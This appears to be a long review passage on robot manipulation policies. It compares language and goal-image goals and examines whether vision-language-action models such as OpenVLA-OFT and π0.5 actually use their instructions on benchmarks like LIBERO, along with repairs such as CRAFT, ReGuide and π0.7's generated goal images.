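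The third term, temporal alignment, is the new one. It gives each state a vector similar to those of the states that soon follow it. During training, the gap between a state and the later state it is paired with is random and averages about 20 steps, or four seconds of robot time. Longer gaps are increasingly rare.

#### How this helps the robot chain steps

Suppose one training recording shows the robot opening a drawer, and another begins with the drawer open and ends with a mushroom on the table. A user then asks the robot to put the mushroom on the table, but the drawer is closed. No recording starts with the drawer closed and ends with the mushroom on the table, so plain behavioral cloning doesn't train the policy to open the drawer first.

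Temporal alignment supplies a link through the state that the recordings share, the open drawer:

1. In the second recording, the mushroom on the table follows the open drawer. Training therefore makes the goal vector for the mushroom similar to the state vector for the open drawer.
2. An open drawer usually stays open for the next few frames. Training therefore also makes the goal vector for "drawer open" similar to that same state vector.
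3. The two goal vectors end up similar to each other. In front of a closed drawer, the policy responds to the mushroom goal much as it would to the goal of an open drawer, and opens it.
4. The scene now looks like the start of the second recording, so the policy can finish the task.

Nobody has to break the task into steps, and the robot doesn't plan ahead when it is in use. Devin and colleagues also structured the space of goals, but they did so by making the plan vectors for the parts of a task add up to the vector for the whole.

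Myers and colleagues also prove that when a task is α times as long as the training recordings, with α between 1 and 2, the average error in the policy's actions grows by at most (α − 1)/2α. For a task twice as long, that limit is 0.25, where 1 is the largest possible error. The proof assumes that training finds the best possible vectors and that the policy acts as if it had inferred the intermediate states. The limit is the same for sentences and goal images, so the theory gives no reason to expect one form to chain steps better than the other.

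### Thirteen tasks on a real robot

The policy trained on BridgeData V2, with five extra paraphrases of each sentence. Myers and colleagues then tested it in four scenes that were absent from the data, on 13 tasks in four sets:

- **One step:** opening a drawer, closing it, and putting a mushroom in it.
- **Concatenated:** repeating similar moves in any order, such as putting several spoons on plates or folding in the corners of a cloth.
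- **Semantic generalization:** moving several food items after an instruction such as "put the food items on the plate".
- **Dependent steps:** tasks meant to require one step before the next, such as opening a drawer and then taking out a mushroom.

The training data includes similar versions of the single steps but not the longer tasks. The three multi-step sets therefore test new sequences of familiar steps, not new pairings within a step, such as putting a familiar object into a familiar container for the first time.

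| Task set | Trials with each form | Success with a sentence | Success with a goal image |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step | 30 | 22 (73%) | 25 (83%) |
| Concatenated | 26 | 23 (88%) | 23 (88%) |
| Semantic generalization | 25 | 21 (84%) | 15 (60%) |
| Dependent steps | 30 | 18 (60%) | 13 (43%) |

These totals combine each task's success rate with its number of trials, which ranged from five to ten. If every task counts equally, the success rate on the concatenated set is 90% with sentences and about 93% with images.

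Two labels in the paper's results table don't match the averages in its text. The table labels "sweep to the right" a one-step task, but the text averages it with the concatenated tasks. The table also labels moving a bell pepper and then sweeping a towel as concatenated, but the text counts it as dependent. The table above follows the text, which agrees with the paper's full list of tasks. With the printed labels, the gap on dependent tasks would be much wider, at 65% with sentences and 35% with images.

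Any of these gaps could be due to chance. The largest, 24 points on semantic generalization, is about two standard errors. If sentences and goal images worked equally well, a gap at least that large would occur about 11% of the time. The gaps on the one-step and dependent tasks are smaller relative to their standard errors. Across all the multi-step tasks, the robot succeeded in 62 of 81 trials with sentences and 51 of 81 with images, which suggests that sentences work better but is not conclusive.

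### Why might sentences do better on longer tasks?

A final image doesn't show the order of the steps, which could explain the gap on dependent tasks, but the results on individual tasks don't support this explanation very well.

| Task | Sentence (%) | Goal image (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Take the mushroom out of the closed drawer | 60 | 40 |
| Put the corn on the plate, then the sushi in the pot | 70 | 30 |
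| Move the bell pepper, then sweep the towel | 50 | 60 |

The order matters in the bell pepper task, because the pepper has to come off the towel before the robot sweeps it, yet images did slightly better than sentences there. The robot could put the corn and the sushi in their places in either order, yet sentences had their widest lead of all 13 tasks there. In the mushroom task, the sentence mentions opening the drawer, but a picture of the finished scene would normally show the open drawer too.

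A second possibility is that a sentence names each part of the task, so the robot is less likely to leave one out. This might help explain the corn and sushi result, but it doesn't fit the semantic tasks, where the instructions were "put the food items on the plate", "put the food items in the bowl" and "put everything in the bowl". These instructions named no specific food, while the goal images showed exactly which items had to move. The robot still did better with sentences on all three tasks, by 20 to 30 points.

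A goal image taken from the side may also not show food inside a container, such as sushi at the bottom of a pot. But sentences led goal images by 20 points even when the food went on a plate, where it stayed visible. In the tests by Walke and colleagues, the plain image-conditioned policy had no trouble putting corn in a pot.

The instructions may have helped because they were vague. After the robot has put one item on the plate, "put the food items on the plate" still correctly describes what remains to be done. A policy could finish the task by repeating one familiar move until all the food was on the plate. A goal image with three moved objects differs from the starting scene in more ways than most goal images did in training. This would explain why sentences led by 30 points with three items and by 20 with two. By the same reasoning, sentences should also have led when the robot had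 to move several spoons, but on the plates task it scored 100% with images and 80% with sentences.

None of these explanations fits every task, and with five to ten trials per task, some of the differences are probably due to chance. Researchers could test sentences that name each food item, since Myers and colleagues used only one wording per task. They could also show the robot a series of goal images, one per step. If it then did as well with images as with sentences, the likely cause of the earlier gap would be that a single image leaves out the intermediate steps.

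### The training method mattered more than the form of the goal

Myers and colleagues ran the same 13 tasks with four other policies: GRIF, Octo, plain behavioral cloning and advantage-weighted regression (AWR). GRIF in this setup amounts to TRA without temporal alignment. Behavioral cloning used separate policies for sentences and images. AWR is a form of reinforcement learning that gives more weight to recorded actions that seem to bring the goal closer. Each cell gives the average success rate in percent with sentences, then with goal images. Most of the scores for the four other policies come from five trials per task.

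| Policy | One step | Concatenated | Semantic | Dependent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRA | 73 / 83 | 90 / 93 | 83 / 60 | 60 / 43 |
| GRIF | 53 / 47 | 25 / 15 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 13 |
| Plain cloning | 47 / 67 | 30 / 25 | 33 / 13 | 13 / 7 |
| Octo | 40 / 67 | 25 / 45 | 7 / 27 | 33 / 20 |
| AWR | 47 / 60 | 15 / 35 | 43 / 47 | 7 / 0 |

Temporal alignment raised success on the three multi-step sets by 60 to 83 points with sentences and by 30 to 78 points with images. Within TRA, switching between sentences and images changed success by at most about 24 points on any set.

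GRIF may be too weak a baseline here, since it did worse than plain cloning on most sets. But TRA also beats plain cloning on the multi-step sets, by 47 to 60 points with sentences and 37 to 68 points with images. On single steps, which require no chaining, its advantage is only 27 points with sentences and 17 with images.

Comparing TRA with the other policies helps show which results are particular to it. Four of the five policies did better with images on single steps, and four did better with sentences on dependent steps. Several of these differences amount to one or two trials, but they agree in direction. The direction varied on the semantic tasks, where TRA and plain cloning did better with sentences but Octo did better with images by 20 points. Octo received the same images, so the other two policies' weaker results with images can't be due to the images alone.

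On single steps, Octo scored 27 points higher with goal images than with sentences, close to the 25% that Ghosh and colleagues had reported. Its training data had fewer sentences than images, so training could again plausibly explain the gap.

AWR often stopped after the first part of a task. In one test, it put a banana in the bowl and left the other food on the table, although the goal image showed all the food in the bowl. Myers and colleagues also combined AWR with temporal alignment, which did not significantly change TRA's results. TRA mostly failed by closing the gripper too early or opening it too late, because the policy judged depth poorly.

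### Evidence from other tests of the method

TRA's gains were much smaller in simulation. Myers and colleagues tested it on OGBench, a set of simulated tasks that specify goals as states to reach, without sentences. Five of the tests provide only short recordings that the agent has to join together. TRA did better than plain cloning on four of them, by 3 to 17 points, but 7.5 points worse on one in which the agent has to move a ball. On the hardest maze, it reached the goal less than 9% of the time. Temporal alignment therefore generally helps with chaining, but the very large gains on the real robot may be due to the particular tasks used there or the small number of trials.

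No other group appears to have repeated the robot tests, but later research has examined the type of loss that TRA uses. Ziarko, Bortkiewicz and colleagues (2025) found in *Contrastive Representations for Temporal Reasoning* that standard temporal contrastive training often fails to capture the order of events because the network relies on irrelevant features. For example, a network could learn that two frames belong together because they share a tablecloth, without learning which states lead to which. The 24 environments in BridgeData V2 would allow that shortcut, though nobody has checked whether TRA uses it.

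*Self-Predictive Representations for Combinatorial Generalization in Behavioral Cloning* (2025) replaces the contrastive loss with one that trains the network to predict its own vector for a future state. Plain cloning with goal states and this added loss had the best average score of the methods tested on OGBench. The paper also argues that its vectors reflect the distance in time between states better than contrastive ones do. This supports linking present and future states, but suggests that TRA's loss isn't the best way to do it. The paper doesn't address whether sentences or images make better goals.

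Recent policies often take a goal image in addition to a sentence. *Open-HumanWAM* (2026) describes a version of a 16-billion-parameter model that takes both, meant to let another AI system specify the desired result. *GIFT* (2026) adds model-generated goal images to CogACT, a policy already trained to follow sentences. The images improved its results, but when the researchers removed the sentences and kept the images, success on grasping and stacking fell to 0%. The policy had learned its skills with sentences as goals, and brief further training with images didn't replace that. The same caution applies in reverse to Octo, which was trained far more with images than with sentences.

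## Whether vision-language-action models use the instruction

If every scene in the training data comes with a single task, a robot's policy can carry out its instruction without using it, by recognizing the scene and doing the task paired with it. Comparisons between language and other forms of goal usually assume that the language-conditioned policy uses its instruction. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 tested this assumption on vision-language-action models and found that it was often false. Some models ignored the instruction when the scene alone was enough to identify the task. Others responded to the instruction but couldn't recombine its parts.

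### When the scene gives the task away

Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *LangForce*, describe the problem with an inequality from information theory:

I(ℓ; a | v) ≤ H(ℓ | v)

Here v is the camera image, ℓ is the instruction and a is the action. The left side measures how much information the instruction adds about the action once the image is known. The right side measures how uncertain the instruction is given the image. If a picture of a cabinet always comes with "open the cabinet", the right side is zero, so the left side is too. If ten tasks are equally common in one scene, the right side is log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits, and a policy that ignores the instruction will make many errors in training.

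The inequality describes the training data, not the trained policy. It shows that a policy can ignore the instruction without increasing its training loss, but a policy might still learn to use it. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), however, argue in *APT* that training tends to settle on a policy that needs only the image, because such a policy is simpler.

Most of the experiments use LIBERO, a simulated benchmark in which a robot arm handles household objects. It has four suites of ten tasks, with 50 demonstrations per task:

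- **LIBERO-Spatial:** the ten tasks share one goal and differ only in where the objects start.
- **LIBERO-Object:** each task has a different target, surrounded by its own arrangement of other objects.
- **LIBERO-Goal:** one scene supports all ten tasks.
- **LIBERO-Long:** each task joins several steps.

The standard test reuses the training tasks with slightly different starting positions. Lian and colleagues trained one model with instructions and another without them, and measured the success rate of each.

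| Suite | With instructions | Without instructions |
|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-Spatial | 97.8 | 90.2 |
| LIBERO-Object | 98.8 | 99.6 |
| LIBERO-Long | 92.0 | 86.0 |
| LIBERO-Goal | 97.4 | 9.8 |

On three of the four LIBERO suites, a robot that never received an instruction succeeded nearly as often as one that did. On the fourth, LIBERO-Goal, it succeeded about one time in ten, as it would if it performed the same one of the ten tasks every time. High scores on the other three suites are therefore weak evidence that a model understands language.

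The same shortcut was less useful outside the training scenes. Lian and colleagues trained models with and without instructions on the same real-robot recordings, then tested them in SimplerEnv, a simulator that looks different from those recordings. The model without instructions almost never succeeded, which they take as the main evidence that shortcuts fail in new surroundings. However, the model with instructions scored 55.2%, so it can't have been relying on the shortcut alone.

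### Removing and swapping instructions

If a model trained without instructions does well on a benchmark, the benchmark doesn't require them. Models trained with instructions may still use them, and to find out whether they do, researchers have to change the instructions they give those models.

In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) reworded the instructions for ten models. Success fell by 25 percentage points on average, less than with most of the other changes they tried, such as moving the camera. When they gave OpenVLA-OFT, one of the strongest of the ten, no instruction, its success on LIBERO-Object hardly changed, but it fell almost to zero when they blacked out every camera. Success also fell almost to zero when they changed the requested object, for example from the alphabet soup to the tomato sauce in the same scene, and the robot usually kept going for the original object.

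The results agree less on which suites need the instruction. Fei and colleagues write that removing it caused a large drop in performance only on LIBERO-Long, but the model that Lian and colleagues trained without instructions did well on LIBERO-Long and failed on LIBERO-Goal.

In *LIBERO-PRO*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) found similar behavior in OpenVLA, π0 and π0.5. In one task, the robot had to put a bottle of salad dressing in a basket. The robot made nearly the same movements when the instruction was "xxx". When the researchers replaced the dressing with a can of soup, it grasped the soup, and when they removed the dressing, it closed its gripper on air.

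The most informative test is in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) by Xie and Alanwar, who kept the objects' starting positions fixed and replaced the instruction with one for another task that was possible in the same scene. A program then checked which task the robot had completed. They ran 21,350 episodes with OpenVLA-OFT and 5,400 with π0.5, including some with gibberish or an empty instruction. The table gives the percentage of episodes with each outcome.

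| Suite and instruction | Outcome | OpenVLA-OFT | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-Goal, swapped | Did the instructed task | 97 | 97 |
| LIBERO-Goal, unreadable | Did the intended task | 10–13 | 7–12 |
| LIBERO-Object, swapped | Did the instructed task | 0–1 | 28 |
| LIBERO-Object, swapped | Did the scene's original task | 97–100 | 30 |
| LIBERO-Object, unreadable | Did the scene's original task | 97–100 | 62–72 |
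| LIBERO-Spatial, unreadable | Did the scene's original task | 61–64 | 76–79 |

OpenVLA-OFT almost always followed the instruction when nothing else identified the task, but ignored it when the layout did. Training a separate copy of the model for each LIBERO suite didn't cause this difference, because a single copy trained on all four suites followed 98% of swapped instructions on LIBERO-Goal and none on LIBERO-Object.

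When the instructions on LIBERO-Goal were unreadable, the robot fell back on a default task, either turning on the stove or putting the bowl on it. Its few successes came from episodes where that was the intended task. The robot didn't need the exact wording of an instruction, since it did as well with paraphrases as with the original and still completed 74% of the tasks when it received only the content words.

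π0.5 behaved differently on LIBERO-Object. It did the instructed task in 28% of episodes, the scene's original task in 30%, and neither in the other 42%. The instruction clearly affected this model, but it often led to a failure.

### When the instruction retrieves an old location

π0.5 completed neither task in 42% of episodes, which may have a simple explanation. In *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) recorded where the gripper first closed in five LIBERO-Object tasks, to separate finding the right object from handling it successfully. They tested six models in two ways.

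In one test, the scene stayed the same but the instruction named a different object in it. OpenVLA-OFT and two other models went to the location of the scene's original target, as if the instruction hadn't changed. π0 and π0-FAST, and usually π0.5, used the instruction to recall where the newly requested object had been in its own training task, and went there even if another object was now in that place.

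In the other test, the requested object swapped places with another one, and the instruction stayed the same. Five of the six models almost always closed the gripper at the requested object's old location. π0.5 reached the moved object in 42 of 200 episodes.

π0.5 could often see where the object had gone. The instruction influences its actions by two routes. On one, the object's name first affects how the network processes the image, which helps it find the object. On the other, the part of the network that produces actions uses the words directly. Zhang, Li and colleagues blocked each route in turn and counted successful reaches more strictly, leaving out cases that an old location could explain. The unmodified model reached the moved object in 29 of 200 episodes. Blocking the image route reduced this to 0, while blocking the direct route raised it to 64. In the original scenes, where the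 two routes lead to the same place, the model reached its target in 199 of 200 episodes with the direct route blocked.

Their repair requires no retraining. It adjusts the model's prediction v at each step of generating an action:

ṽ = v + 5v_g − v_d

Here v_g is the part of the prediction that depends on the image route, and v_d is the part that depends on the direct route. The repair therefore strengthens v_g and removes v_d. With moved targets on LIBERO-Object, π0.5 reached the right object in 52.6% of episodes after the repair, up from 22.0%, and full success rose from 16.6% to 40.8%. Success on the original LIBERO tasks fell slightly, from 96.7% to 95.2%. When the requested task was changed instead of the object's position, the gain was much smaller, from 29.6% to 34.3% across three suites.

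When π0.5 and SmolVLA, a smaller model, failed on LIBERO-Spatial with moved objects, they had usually reached the right object but then failed to grasp, move or place it. π0.5 reached the right object in 90.0% of episodes but completed the task in only 45.2%. SmolVLA reached it in 88.8% and never completed the task. Jang and colleagues similarly believed that control was the bottleneck in BC-Z.

It is also uncertain how often π0.5 succeeds on changed tasks. Xu and colleagues report a success rate of 0% to 1% on the changed tasks of LIBERO-PRO, while *Seeing Is Not Reaching* reports 29.6%. Different versions of the model or the test might explain the gap, but the two papers' results for moved targets in LIBERO-Object are close, at 17% and 16.6%.

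### New pairs of familiar objects and destinations

Changing the instruction to that of another training task shows whether a model uses the instruction. A test of compositional generalization must also ask for a combination that was absent from training. *Same Scene, Different Task* runs such a test in LIBERO-Goal, where a model can't tell the task from the scene. Six of the ten training tasks put an object somewhere, such as the wine bottle on the rack or the bowl on the stove. The new tasks recombine those objects and destinations into five new pairs, such as the wine bottle on the stove. Each model had 150 attempts at each task. The last three columns show what the robot did when given the new pairs, as percentages of all attempts at those pairs.

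| Model | Success on familiar pairs (%) | Success on new pairs (%) | Familiar task with the right object (%) | Familiar task with the right destination (%) | No recognizable task (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | 94.6 | 2.9 | 9.6 | 48.8 | 38.1 |
| π0.5 | 97.4 | 50.9 | 38.4 | 2.8 | 7.9 |
| π0-FAST | 88.8 | 19.5 | 41.9 | 4.1 | 33.7 |
| GR00T N1.7 | 96.1 | 2.0 | 39.3 | 25.5 | 31.3 |

All four models could tell the training instructions apart, since they nearly always did the instructed task when a scene allowed several. They still did much worse on new pairs of objects and destinations. When the robot completed a wrong task, it almost always used the object or the destination named in the instruction. For example, π0.5 picked up the wine bottle as instructed but put it on the rack instead of the stove. A model can evidently use whole instructions to choose among familiar tasks without using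 each part of an instruction separately.

Success rates varied widely between pairs, which the averages don't show. π0-FAST succeeded 88% of the time at putting the cream cheese on the plate but at most 7.3% of the time on any other new pair. π0.5's success rate ranged from 22% to 79%. Five pairs are therefore too few to estimate precisely how well each model recombines what it has learned.

#### Training on instructions that nobody demonstrated

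The same paper's simulated test with colored cubes and plates is harder because training covers only the four same-color pairs out of 16. After ordinary fine-tuning, π0.5 succeeded on 100% of the familiar pairs and 8.4% of the 12 new ones. π0 and GR00T N1.7 scored below 3% on the new pairs.

The repair, CRAFT, changes the instruction attached to a recorded moment. Suppose the robot is reaching for the yellow cube, and the new instruction asks for the green cube on the yellow plate. No recording shows the correct movement from this exact position, but others show the robot reaching for the green cube. CRAFT uses them in three steps:

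1. The network produces one vector for the skill that the robot needs now, from the image and the instruction, and another for the current state, from the image alone.
2. CRAFT takes the skill vector produced with the changed instruction and combines it with the state vector from a recording of the robot reaching for the green cube.
3. Training requires the network to predict the movement in that second recording, so the skill vector for the changed instruction has to represent reaching for the green cube.

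If the new instruction changes only the plate, the correct movement stays the same while the robot is reaching for the cube, so training uses the original recording for that stage. This teaches the robot to pick up the cube the same way whatever the destination. Without this part of the method, π0.5's success rate on new pairs was 14.7%, compared with 84.2% for the full method. CRAFT also raised the success rate of π0 to 64.3% and that of GR00T N1.7 to 72.1%. On a real robot, π0.5 succeeded in 43 of 60 attempts at new pairs with CRAFT and 9 of 60 without it. Each version succeeded in 19 of 20 attempts at familiar pairs.

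The gain is large, but CRAFT trains on instructions for the tested pairs, because the changed instructions must describe pairs that nobody demonstrated, and in this test those are exactly the 12 test pairs. Similarly, Lake and Baroni's shuffled word meanings gave a network practice with "jump" in positions that SCAN withheld. CRAFT also assumes that every task has the same order of steps. When the task added a third step, pressing a colored button, success on new combinations was lower, at 62.6% for π0.5 and 31.9% for GR00T N1.7.

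#### Moving the gripper to the right place

In *Correcting WHERE, Preserving HOW*, Zhang and colleagues ask whether robots fail on new combinations because they go to the wrong place or because they can't do the required movement. They write the chance of completing a step as a product:

P(success) = P(reaching the right place) × P(success after reaching it)

Their method, ReGuide, addresses the first factor and leaves the trained model unchanged. A separate module identifies the object and destination in the instruction and supplies their positions. ReGuide uses the model's predicted movements to check where the arm is heading. If the arm is going to the wrong object or making no progress, ReGuide moves the gripper to a position and angle where a grasp of a similar object began in the training demonstrations. The model then takes over again.

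The test changes one thing at a time in LIBERO tasks. Each changed condition has four tasks with 50 attempts per task, and the scores are success rates in percent.

| What changed | OpenVLA-OFT | OpenVLA-OFT with ReGuide | π0.5 | π0.5 with ReGuide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 97.6 | 96.8 | 94.0 | 94.2 |
| The destination | 13.5 | 87.0 | 40.5 | 96.0 |
| The object to move | 1.5 | 49.0 | 25.0 | 93.0 |
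| The scene, with the same instruction | 6.5 | 74.5 | 41.0 | 94.5 |
| The object, to one never handled in training | 34.5 | 72.5 | 49.5 | 94.5 |

In the row for a changed scene, both models' success rates fell by more than half even though the instruction was familiar, so the difficulty can't have been understanding a new combination of words. The last row is for a test of new objects, not recombination.

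These scores use object positions taken directly from the simulator. With ReGuide and positions estimated from camera images, π0.5 averaged 87.5% over the four kinds of change, compared with 94.5% with exact positions and 39.0% without ReGuide. On a real robot, ReGuide raised success on new pairings of trained objects and destinations from 7 of 80 attempts to 73 of 80.

These results depended heavily on the model's own skills. Zhang and colleagues let ReGuide bring the gripper to the right place, then replaced the model's movements with a fixed routine of lowering the gripper and closing it. Success in simulation fell from 94.5% to 38.1%. So π0.5 could usually still grasp the object, and mainly failed to go to the right place. OpenVLA-OFT and GR00T N1.7 had more trouble after arriving. With ReGuide, each succeeded in 2 of 50 attempts at a task with a moka pot, while π0.5 succeeded in 49.

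In ReGuide, a separate program works out which object goes where, and the model contributes movements that it learned in other combinations. The results therefore don't show that the models can recombine instructions. A goal image of the finished table likewise gives the policy a combination that is already worked out.

Simply increasing the influence of the instruction was far less effective. A method called CAG, which compares the model's predictions with and without the instruction and amplifies the difference, raised π0.5's average success rate on the changed tasks only from 39.0% to 41.4%, and reduced its success rate on the original tasks from 94.0% to 81.4%. The two routes found in *Seeing Is Not Reaching* suggest that this is because amplifying the whole effect of an instruction also strengthens its pull toward an old location.

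### Two tasks in one instruction

Models can also fail when an instruction combines two tasks they do well separately. Zhou, Xu and colleagues gave a robot the instructions "pick up the bowl and place it on the stove" and "turn on the stove". It succeeded at each but consistently failed when a single instruction asked for both.

Xu and colleagues examined this failure on a real robot. One task was to put certain items in a storage box and close it, and the other was to put an object on a plate or in another container. π0.5 and their own model each succeeded more than 80% of the time on either task alone. Both models also did well when the robot received the two instructions one after the other, even when the researchers changed the verbs and nouns or swapped objects between the tasks. When one long instruction described both tasks, π0.5 almost always failed, while their model continued to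 do well.

π0.5 tended to continue with the first task and tried to put every object in the storage box. Every object was familiar and the movements were the same in both conditions, so the problem was neither vocabulary nor control. A user could avoid this failure by giving one instruction at a time.

Vision-language-action models usually add a new, untrained network for producing actions to a pretrained vision-language model. Xu and colleagues' fix was to train the model in two stages. They first trained the action network on images and recorded movements without instructions, then added the instructions and trained the whole model. The first stage gives the action network useful skills before it has to learn from data in which the instruction seems unnecessary.

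The effect of this change is clearest in a separate simulated test that kept the rest of the model the same. The first stage raised success from 56% to 84% with unseen objects, from 34% to 58% when the surroundings were new as well, and from 88% to 98% with familiar objects. These are tests of new objects, so they don't measure how much the method helps with new pairs. On LIBERO-PRO, the full model still failed most of the time, averaging 27% success compared with 11% for π0.5.

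### Is narrow data to blame, or language?

One could argue that these results show a problem with the training data rather than with language as a way of giving goals. OpenVLA-OFT is good evidence for this, because the same model, after the same training, followed instructions in scenes with several tasks and ignored them in scenes with only one. Lian and colleagues therefore recommend collecting more data in ambiguous scenes, where only the instruction reveals the task.

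Agents can fail in the same way when their goals are given without words. Wang, Wu and colleagues trained a robot arm with index numbers as goals, and it almost always failed on new combinations until its training included more varied ones. Its sparsest training set resembled the one with four cubes and four plates, so the low scores on the cube test are poor evidence that the problem is specific to goals given as sentences.

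The inequality at the start of this section also applies when ℓ is a goal image or a demonstration. The policy still gains little from using ℓ when the scene determines the right action.

However, the amount of information in the scene doesn't fully explain what models learn to use. Xie and Alanwar tried to create a shortcut by painting a small colored square in a corner of every LIBERO-Goal training image, with a different color for each task, and fine-tuning OpenVLA on the result. The square identified the task as reliably as the instruction did. When the square and the instruction indicated different tasks in the test, the robot still followed 92% of the instructions, compared with 93% for a version trained without squares. When the instructions were unreadable, the version trained with squares did the task that matched the square only 7% to 8% of the time.

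Xie and Alanwar suggest that the model did not have to learn what the squares meant because it could already predict the actions from the instructions. A model may rely on whichever sufficient clue it learns first. A pretrained vision network can easily recognize an arrangement of objects, but it has to learn the meaning of an arbitrary colored square from scratch. A small square may also be hard to detect. In either case, having one task per scene allows a shortcut but does not guarantee that a model will take it, which fits the finding that π0.5 and OpenVLA-OFT behaved very differently on the same LIBERO scenes.

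Some of the repairs also worked without new demonstrations. CRAFT learned new pairs from recordings that ordinary fine-tuning had not used well. Lian and colleagues added a training objective that rewards the model when its internal representation of an action helps to predict the instruction. This raised success in SimplerEnv from 55.2% to 66.5%. Xu and colleagues report that, on LIBERO-PRO, the resulting model did better than π0.5 when the requested task changed, with 10% to 48% success across the four suites, but worse when objects moved. Better data may be the most direct remedy, but the training method also affects how much a model learns from the data it has.

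These results are evidence against the hope that recurring words in instructions are enough to produce recombination. Even pretraining on a great deal of text and many images didn't ensure it. π0.5's pretraining probably helps explain its lead over the other models, but the model still failed on about half of the new pairs in LIBERO-Goal. Its successor, π0.7 (2026), has undergone tests designed to conflict with the biases in its training data.

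All eight of these studies gave the goals as sentences, so they examined only whether policies use language. Policies can also ignore demonstrations, as ICRT probably did after training only on DROID recordings. Liang, He and colleagues ran a test similar to an instruction swap by changing the goal shown in a demonstration. A policy trained only to predict actions followed the change much less often than their policy did, so it must often have ignored the demonstration.

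A goal image might be harder to ignore than an instruction, since it shows exactly where everything should end up, which varies between recordings of the same task. But a policy could still choose the task from the scene and use the image only for those details, or only to copy the arm's final position. A direct test would start from a LIBERO-Object scene and give the robot a goal image or demonstration in which a different object goes into the basket. The program that checked the swapped instructions could then record whether the robot followed the new goal or did the scene's original task.

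## π0.7: language combined with generated goal images

π0.7, the successor to π0.5, can work with a second model that turns each instruction into pictures of the result. The pictures show what the robot's cameras should see once the robot has done what the sentence asks, and π0.7 acts on the sentence and the pictures together. Physical Intelligence, the company behind both π models, published it in April 2026. On most kinds of unfamiliar task, the robot did better with the pictures than with sentences alone. This isn't evidence that goal images generalize better than language, because the pictures themselves come from sentences.

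### From the instruction to the movement

Suppose someone asks a robot to clean a kitchen. Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026), in *π0.7*, divide the work into four steps:

1. The user gives the overall task, "clean the kitchen".
2. A high-level policy puts the next subtask into words, such as "open the fridge door". A person can do this instead.
3. An image generator takes the subtask sentence and the current camera images, and draws the scene as it should look at the end of the subtask. It makes one picture for the front camera and one for each wrist camera.
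4. The policy takes the task, the subtask, the pictures and the recent camera images, and produces the next 50 steps of movement. The robot carries out 15 or 25 of them before the policy produces new ones.

The generator makes new pictures whenever the subtask changes, and otherwise every four seconds. A set takes 1.25 seconds on four data-center processors, and the robot keeps moving in the meantime. In symbols, the last two steps are

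g ~ p(g | o, ℓ̂, m)

a ~ π(a | o, ℓ, ℓ̂, g, m, c)

Here o is what the cameras show, ℓ is the task, ℓ̂ is the subtask, g is the set of goal images and a is the movement. The label m describes how fast and how well the robot should work, and c selects one of two ways to control the arm. The image generator never receives the overall task ℓ, so if the robot has to put a familiar object in a place where it has never put that object before, the generator can get that combination only from the subtask sentence ℓ̂.

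The goal images add detail that the instruction lacks. "Open the fridge door" doesn't specify how the gripper should hold the handle, but an image from the wrist camera's viewpoint can show the grip.

The label m lets the policy learn from slow, clumsy and failed attempts without imitating their faults. In training, the label gives each recording's speed, its quality from 1 to 5, and whether the robot made a mistake. In use, it always specifies quality 5 and no mistakes. Ai and colleagues tested these labels on laundry recordings of mixed quality. Adding lower-quality recordings kept improving the policy trained with the labels, but could worsen the one trained without them.

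### Why training leaves out parts of the prompt

Ai and colleagues include goal images in only 25% of the training examples. In 30% of those, they leave out the subtask sentence, so 7.5% of all examples have goal images but no subtask sentence. They also leave out the whole speed and quality label 15% of the time.

One purpose is to teach the policy to work with whichever parts of the prompt are available. GIFT's policy lacked this flexibility and couldn't grasp or stack objects from images alone.

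The other reason is that pictures make the training problem much easier. A policy given the current scene and the scene a few seconds later only has to infer the movement between them. It can often do this without the sentence, much as a policy can ignore its instruction when the scene makes the task obvious. If every training example included pictures, the policy would probably learn little about what the sentences mean.

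Most of the goal images used in training are real frames from later in the same recording. A quarter of these frames come from the end of the subtask, and the rest come from within the next four seconds. The researchers also trained the policy on many generated images, because these contain errors that real frames don't.

### Earlier systems that turned instructions into pictures

*Following Instructions by Imagining and Reaching Visual Goals* (Kanu, Dessalene and colleagues, 2020) introduces Instruction-Following with Imagined Goals, a method tested on a simulated robot arm with instructions such as "move blue puck onto landmark". The method compresses the camera image into a vector. An upper policy uses this vector and the instruction to produce the vector of a desired scene, and a lower policy, which never receives the instruction, moves the arm to make the scene match. The method placed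 pucks more accurately than a two-level agent that received the pucks' exact positions. But it had to learn both vision and language from scratch, and the tests used only 15 instructions for one puck and 22 for two.

Three years later, *Zero-Shot Robotic Manipulation with Pretrained Image-Editing Diffusion Models* (Black, Nakamoto and colleagues, 2023) introduced SuSIE, which starts from an image editor pretrained on a large collection of web images. SuSIE treats an instruction as a request to edit the picture of the robot's table. The editor generates an image of the scene a short time later, and a policy that receives no language moves the arm to reach it. The policy could therefore also learn from the roughly 15,000 recordings in BridgeData V2 that have no language labels.

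SuSIE generalized better than language-conditioned policies, including one with 55 billion parameters. Black and colleagues found that the other policies often identified the task correctly but located objects inaccurately, and that SuSIE's generated goal images improved precision. The language-conditioned robot in BC-Z had similar trouble in the last centimeter of its movements.

π0.7 borrows SuSIE's approach to making pictures, but its policy still receives the sentence. Its generator is also much larger, with 14 billion parameters, compared with about 5 billion for the policy itself. It started as a general model for understanding and editing images, and then learned from robot recordings, videos filmed from people's own viewpoint and other image and video data.

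### Where the pictures helped

Ai and colleagues ran π0.7 on several kinds of unfamiliar task, with and without generated goal images. The robot received language instructions in both conditions. The paper's text describes most of the differences without giving numbers.

| Test | What was unfamiliar | Effect of adding pictures |
|---|---|---|
| "Pick up the fruit on the largest plate" and similar requests | The way the sentence identifies the object | Better |
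| "Reverse Fridge to Microwave" | The direction, since the recordings only went from fridge to microwave | Critical for success |
| Folding towels and shirts on a large two-armed robot | The robot, which had no folding data | Better |
| Using an air fryer or toaster with step-by-step coaching | The whole task | Better |
| Short tasks such as spinning a desk fan or wiping headphones | The object and what to do with it | About the same |

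The two reversed tasks are the closest to compositional generalization in the strict sense. In the fridge task, the robot has to move a plate of food from the microwave to the fridge. In "Reverse Bussing", it has to do the opposite of what the recordings show, putting seven dishes and utensils in the trash and five pieces of trash in the bin for dirty dishes. π0.7 did much better than π0.5 and π0.6 on these tasks, which suggests it relies less on habits tied to the scene. Ai and colleagues describe the pictures as critical only for the fridge task.

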